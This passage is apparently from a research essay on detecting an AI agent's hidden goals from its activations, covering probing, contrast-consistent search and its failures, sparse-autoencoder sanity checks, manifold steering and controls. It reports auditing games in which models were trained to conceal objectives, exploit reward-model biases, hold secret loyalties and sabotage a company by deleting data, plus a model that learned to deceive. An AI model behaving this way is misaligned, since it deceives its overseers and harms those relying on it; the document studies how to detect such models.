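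The autoencoder learned these features without labels, but the researchers already had reflection and backtracking in mind. They describe confidence as a newly discovered behavior, but they also specified this variable in advance, since they found it by searching for the combination of features that made the model's next-token predictions most certain. Steering with these features reduced reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9. Reflection, backtracking and confidence are all ways of working on a problem and could serve many goals.

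#### Objectives that someone has hidden

Auditing games come closer to the problem of an unknown goal. The organizers train a model to have a hidden objective, and the investigators have to discover it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 game in which four teams investigated a language model. The model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Sheshadri and colleagues released a replica so that others could test their methods on it.

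*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty. The models don't admit to these behaviors when asked. An AI agent audits them with different sets of tools so researchers can compare the tools. In another 2026 game, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data, and tested whether its own audits would reveal the sabotage. The models generally sabotaged the company only when people inside it were using them.

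The organizers of these games know the planted objective but the investigators don't, so the labels are used only to check the investigators' answers. A method that found the planted objectives would pass a test that none of the probing studies attempted. The test might still be too easy, because an objective deliberately trained into a model may leave clearer traces than one that arises by accident.

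The three sabotaging models are easier to study than a model whose goal never changes. Their sabotage appears mainly during internal use, so comparing internal with external use could reveal it. But internal and external conversations also differ in topic, wording and much else, and an analyst would have to separate the objective from these differences.

### Guesses and shapes

Researchers found all of these goals and plans partly by guessing what to look for. The planned rhymes relied least on a guess, because the features came from a dictionary trained without labels and contradicted what the researchers had expected. But the researchers had picked a task in which planning would be useful, and earlier studies had reported planning in other models. The Sokoban channels were found by inspecting every channel, but probes had already shown what a plan in this network looks like. The mouse buffers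 explained a surprising result, but every step of that analysis used reward times or positions.

We can use the way each variable is encoded to estimate roughly what a search by shape would have found, assuming the variable dominates the recorded activity.

| Variable | What the researchers started from | Expected barcode |
|---|---|---|
| Goal progress in mice | Reward times and earlier reports of similar cells | A loop |
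| Set of goals in rats | The goals they had set | One piece per set |
| Box and player directions in Sokoban | Two guesses about how the network plans | A few pieces, no loops |
| Goal location on a text grid | The location in the prompt | No long bars |
| Planned rhyme | A question about how the model rhymes | One piece per word |
| Reflection and backtracking | Two known behaviors | At most a few pieces |
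| Confidence | A measure of certainty | No long bars |

The Sokoban plan's four directions lie on a circle, but two simple ways of encoding them would produce no lasting loop. Suppose the network has one channel per direction, with the value 1 for the planned direction and 0 for the others. The four directions are then all 1.41 apart, and "never" is at the origin, at distance 1 from each of them. The five points join into one piece at scale 1, and all the remaining gaps close together at 1.41, so no loop forms. If the directions were instead the corners of a square, "never" would lie at the center and fill the loop as soon as it appeared.

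Looking for changes over time might work better, but which changes to look for depends on how the network stores its plan. In the planning model by Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, the plan shifts toward the present as the agent moves. The Sokoban network mostly stores its plan by place, and activity stays at a square until a box arrives there, so a search for shifting contents would miss the plan.

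Goal progress is the only variable in the table likely to produce a long-lived loop, and it doesn't specify a goal. It would be much harder to see which rewards the mouse will visit. Four different platforms out of nine can form 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 / 4 = 756 repeating sequences, and El-Gaby and colleagues usually recorded three of these sequences in a day. In each one, the activity would trace a closed curve as the mouse repeated its laps. The barcodes could look alike for all 756, because the tasks differ in which neurons fire at each point on the curve.

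## Naming a variable found without labels and testing that it is used

Researchers could identify the ring in the mouse's thalamic activity as heading because a camera had tracked the mouse's head. An agent's goal can't be filmed, so an analyst who finds a loop or a set of clusters in the agent's activations may have no record of the true values to compare it with, even afterward.

The geometry also leaves part of every coordinate open. A circular coordinate can start anywhere and run in either direction, and there are 24 ways to assign four names to four clusters. On a torus, the choice of axes is open too. If α and β are a valid pair of angles, so are

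α′ = aα + bβ and β′ = cα + dβ

for any whole numbers a, b, c and d with ad − bc = ±1. Suppose α is the direction of an agent's goal relative to its body and β is its heading. Then α + β is the direction of the goal in the world, and any two of these three angles describe the torus equally well. Smoothing may favor one pair, but only because of how the points are spaced.

A variable with two values has the same problem in its simplest form, because the geometry doesn't show which side means "yes". In a well-studied attempt to find such a variable, researchers reversed the usual order by naming it first and then searching for it by a property it should have.

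### Searching for truth by its logic

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to read from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. They avoided labels because people can't always judge what a model writes, and a model may learn to write whatever its raters accept. Instead they relied on logic, since a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has three steps:

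1. Answer each question both ways to get a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" ones, and do the same for "No", so that the last word no longer separates them.
3. Train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimizing the average over all pairs of

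[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes probabilities near 0.5. Two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

However, 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which side is true. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate, which requires labels. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the true side without labels. "A and B" is true only if both parts are, so conjunctions should fall on the true side less often than their parts do.

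Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS stayed accurate, at 83.8 percent. A probe trained on one dataset usually worked on others, even when the task was different.

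In one comparison, using the first principal component of the differences within contrast pairs was 70.1 percent accurate without any consistency loss, which raises doubts about the role of logical consistency.

### Other variables with the same logic

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can achieve zero loss, just as truth can. Let h be 1 if the question has the property, such as an even number of letters, and 0 otherwise. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence loss is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. With ten questions, all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of answering them yes or no achieve zero loss.

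The researchers also proved that if the loss treats both answers symmetrically, any probe can be changed to give any other set of answers without changing its loss. These proofs don't show that a linear probe can represent every such property, or that training will find it. The property CCS finds depends on what stands out in the activations, so the researchers ran experiments to see which one it finds.

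In one experiment, researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews. CCS had classified the reviews well before this change, but its accuracy then fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts perfectly. PCA and a standard clustering method also separated the prompts by the added word.

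A more realistic version inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, who judged each review positive or negative at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt only implied Alice's opinion by explaining that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. The other methods were less affected.

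Even the name "Alice's opinion" is uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the proposed answer, an interpretation that fits the results equally well.

A search for a model's goals would face a similar difficulty. A model processing a story may represent what a character wants, and that representation could have every formal property of a goal without being one of the model's goals.

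### Replies and later results

If only a few variables in a model behave like truth, researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

Another response, proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), is to remove the distractions by grouping similar contrast pairs and normalizing each group separately. A prominent difference between groups, such as the word "Banana" versus "Shed", then no longer dominates.

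Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on Llama models. They had the methods choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, with a prompt that said someone agreed with a randomly chosen one. Mentioning this agreement reduced most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5. On political statements, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

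Combining many probes and adding labeled examples from an easier task each helped in some cases, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues tried normalizing by cluster on some of the data and did not think it changed the overall results. The methods often gave political value judgments scores as confident as those for arithmetic, so a confident score doesn't show that the variable has a definite value.

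A variable may also be present but not prominent enough to find. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) compares probes at different layers. The F1 score of label-free probes jumped from about 0.5 to as much as 0.8 between layers, while probes trained with labels showed no such jump. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the "better" of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. A method that looks for mutually predictable labels did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected good poetry with the sun. An agent's goal could be equally idiosyncratic, although an agent that pursues it would have some reason to represent it.

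CCS also needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes. To use CCS to find an agent's goal, someone would have to write statements such as "The agent wants to reach room 12" before training, which requires a guess about the goal.

### Three ways to find a name

**Comparing the variable with many candidates.** An analyst can record everything measurable about the agent and its surroundings, then see what correlates with the new variable. A long list makes chance matches likely. Among 1,000 unrelated candidates that are constant within each episode, we would expect about one to have a correlation stronger than 0.68, positive or negative, over 20 episodes, or stronger than about 0.10 over 1,000 episodes. The name therefore has to be tested on episodes that weren't used to choose it.

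More data doesn't help decide between two candidate labels for a variable if the labels always agree. When a model answers honestly, what is true and what the model says are the same, so a probe could be detecting either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) uses a model that learned to deceive through reward training. In deceptive contexts the two labels are exact opposites, and a randomized code prevents the output token from serving as a proxy for the truth. The same approach could distinguish a written goal from a suspected one.

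**Describing examples automatically.** In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a common procedure. They gave a language model up to 15 passages that strongly activated an SAE feature and asked for a short description. Another copy of the model then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages would activate the feature. Fifty of these activated it, and the other 50 were random passages that did not.

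Random passages make this test fairly easy. If a feature responds only to football scores, the description "sports" may still score well, because few random passages are about sports. A harder test would include sports passages that don't contain football scores. Bhalla and colleagues warn that when features tile a curved variable, describing them one at a time can suggest a false meaning, so the description has to cover the whole group.

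**Translating activations into text.** In December 2025 Anthropic introduced activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that describes activations without needing a specific question. One model turns an activation vector into text, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from the text alone. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries most of the information in the vector. But the words may not have their usual meanings, since the two models could develop a private code.

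A related tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in an intermediate activation affect later output, and uses this to list the words the activation represents. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved it by fitting separate estimates to different clusters of activations and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor results. Their version better revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but they still had to filter out spurious words.

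These tools don't need a list of candidate goals, so they are the most promising of the three approaches when the goal is unknown. But a fluent description can be wrong, and a correct one may only repeat the instructions in the prompt. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Recent models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their outputs reveals less.

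### Readable but unused

Naming a variable doesn't show that the agent uses it. Suppose an activation vector contains two numbers, a and b, which both equal the position of the goal. The next layer calculates 3a + 0b, so only a affects the result. A probe could read the goal perfectly from b, but changing b would do nothing. A probe that gives both numbers equal weight would also be accurate, but half of any edit along its direction would go to b and have no effect. The Sokoban probes seem to have had this problem.

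Deleting a feature tests whether the network needs it. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word, for which the expected effect of deletion is clear. Deleting these features significantly reduced the model's score for the corresponding word in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer, model and autoencoder they tested.

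The effect depended on who had trained the autoencoder. With the LlamaScope family, the word recovered to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98 percent of the time. Other features apparently carried the same information. So if deleting one feature has no effect, the network may still use the variable, and testing this may require removing the whole group of features that carry it.

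Changing the variable to another value is more informative, because the new value predicts a specific change in behavior. It can also help name the variable. If moving the activity a quarter of the way around a ring makes the agent turn toward a place 90 degrees away, we learn what the coordinate controls and which direction around the ring corresponds to which direction of turning. This requires a record of the agent's behavior but not of its goal.

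### Steering along a curve

The usual way to change a variable is to add a fixed vector to the activations, which moves them in a straight line. On a curved manifold, this can produce activations that never occur naturally. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the center, roughly equally far from every day. The midpoint of the shorter arc is on the circle, between Tuesday and Wednesday.

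Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, with similar tasks for months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. If h₀ and h₁ are the starting and final activations, the straight path is

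h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁,

where t runs from 0 to 1. For the curved path, they applied the same formula to positions along the curve, then converted each position back into an activation:

h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁),

where s(u) is the activation at position u, and u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the start and end.

Researchers replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a curved path, did the same for a straight path, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. On the curved path, probability moved steadily through neighboring answers, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it jumped between answers that were not neighbors, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single valid answer.

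To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, the behavior manifold, to the model's normal answer probabilities and added up how far the steered probabilities were from it. On average, the curved paths stayed about 2.8 times closer to this curve.

They also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the behavior manifold and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting path, called the pullback, resembled the activation curve more closely than a straight line did.

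| Task | Deviation from normal outputs, curved path | Deviation, straight path | Match to activation curve (R²), pullback | Match (R²), straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The pullback is stronger evidence than the fitted curve. The curve passes through the average activation for every answer in order, so a path along it from Monday to Thursday must pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. The search for the pullback did not require the path to follow that curve.

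The method also worked in two dimensions. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and showed the model a random walk among them. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the predicted row while leaving the column nearly the same, and moving along the other did the reverse.

The example closest to an agent's view of the world was a small recurrent network that predicted video frames of a car in a valley. Steering the network's activations along the curve they formed made the car move smoothly up the hill, while steering them in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the behavior manifold, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances.

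In all of these experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues used labels to fit the curves, either the correct answers and their order or the car's position. They leave fitting the curves without labels to future work. The steered variables were also the outputs themselves, so a change was easy to recognize. A goal would affect behavior less directly, through many actions that depend on the situation. The researchers haven't yet tested variables that influence the output only through intermediate steps.

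### Controls

Each of these controls addresses a different way in which a convincing result could be wrong:

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the activity, keeping whole episodes intact | The shape would appear without coordination between units |
| Repeat the analysis on an untrained network | The shape comes from the input or the architecture |
| Repeat it with random groups of features | Almost any group would pass the test |
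| Make equally large edits in random directions | Any disturbance would have changed the behavior |
| Test the same coordinate in new environments | The variable is tied to particular prompts or maps |

The probes that Ehrlich and colleagues used could decode beliefs even from an untrained network. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness, since they can interpret randomly initialized transformers, according to a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues that Korznikov and colleagues cite.

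#### Do sparse autoencoders beat random ones?

As a control for belief geometries, Levinson used random groups of features from a trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues made the autoencoder itself partly random. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, restricting some of them. One version kept the dictionary's directions at their random starting values. Another let those directions move, as long as their cosine with the starting values stayed at least 0.8. In a third, the encoder's directions, which determine what activates each feature, stayed random.

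The version with slightly movable directions did nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders. Its features scored 0.88 on the automated description test, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and it explained 79 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 percent. In a test that edited one fact about a city while leaving others unchanged, it scored up to 0.78, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74.

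This version is only partly random, because a cosine of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which is considerable room for learning in 2,304 dimensions. When the directions were completely fixed, the explained variance fell to 58 percent and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Even so, the best single feature for identifying a concept was as accurate as an ordinary autoencoder's at one level of sparsity, where both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

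Korznikov and colleagues found a clearer reason for caution using simulated data. They combined 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, in 100 dimensions. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the best recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so an autoencoder could miss an unwanted goal that is rarely active.

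Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests, not sparse autoencoders in general. A readable description or a successful edit is weak evidence for a group of features unless the group clearly outperforms a group from a partly random autoencoder.

#### New environments

A variable found in one environment should keep its meaning in another. Each grid cell kept its position on the torus whether the animal was in a box, on a track or asleep. CCS and similar methods were less stable. Farquhar and colleagues found that adding an instruction to interpret questions literally changed these methods' accuracy, even though the correct answers stayed the same.

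New environments should include cases that were rare or absent when the analyst found the variable. Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of rare cases using sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99 percent of the training sequences were safe, no method that relied on those sequences scored above 0.75. A probe trained instead on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 in the larger of two models, but only 0.67 in the smaller one.

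The researchers could measure these failures because they knew which commands were malicious. Models with a deliberately hidden objective allow a similar check for goals. When nobody knows an agent's goal, a label-free method could return the wrong variable with no visible sign of error.
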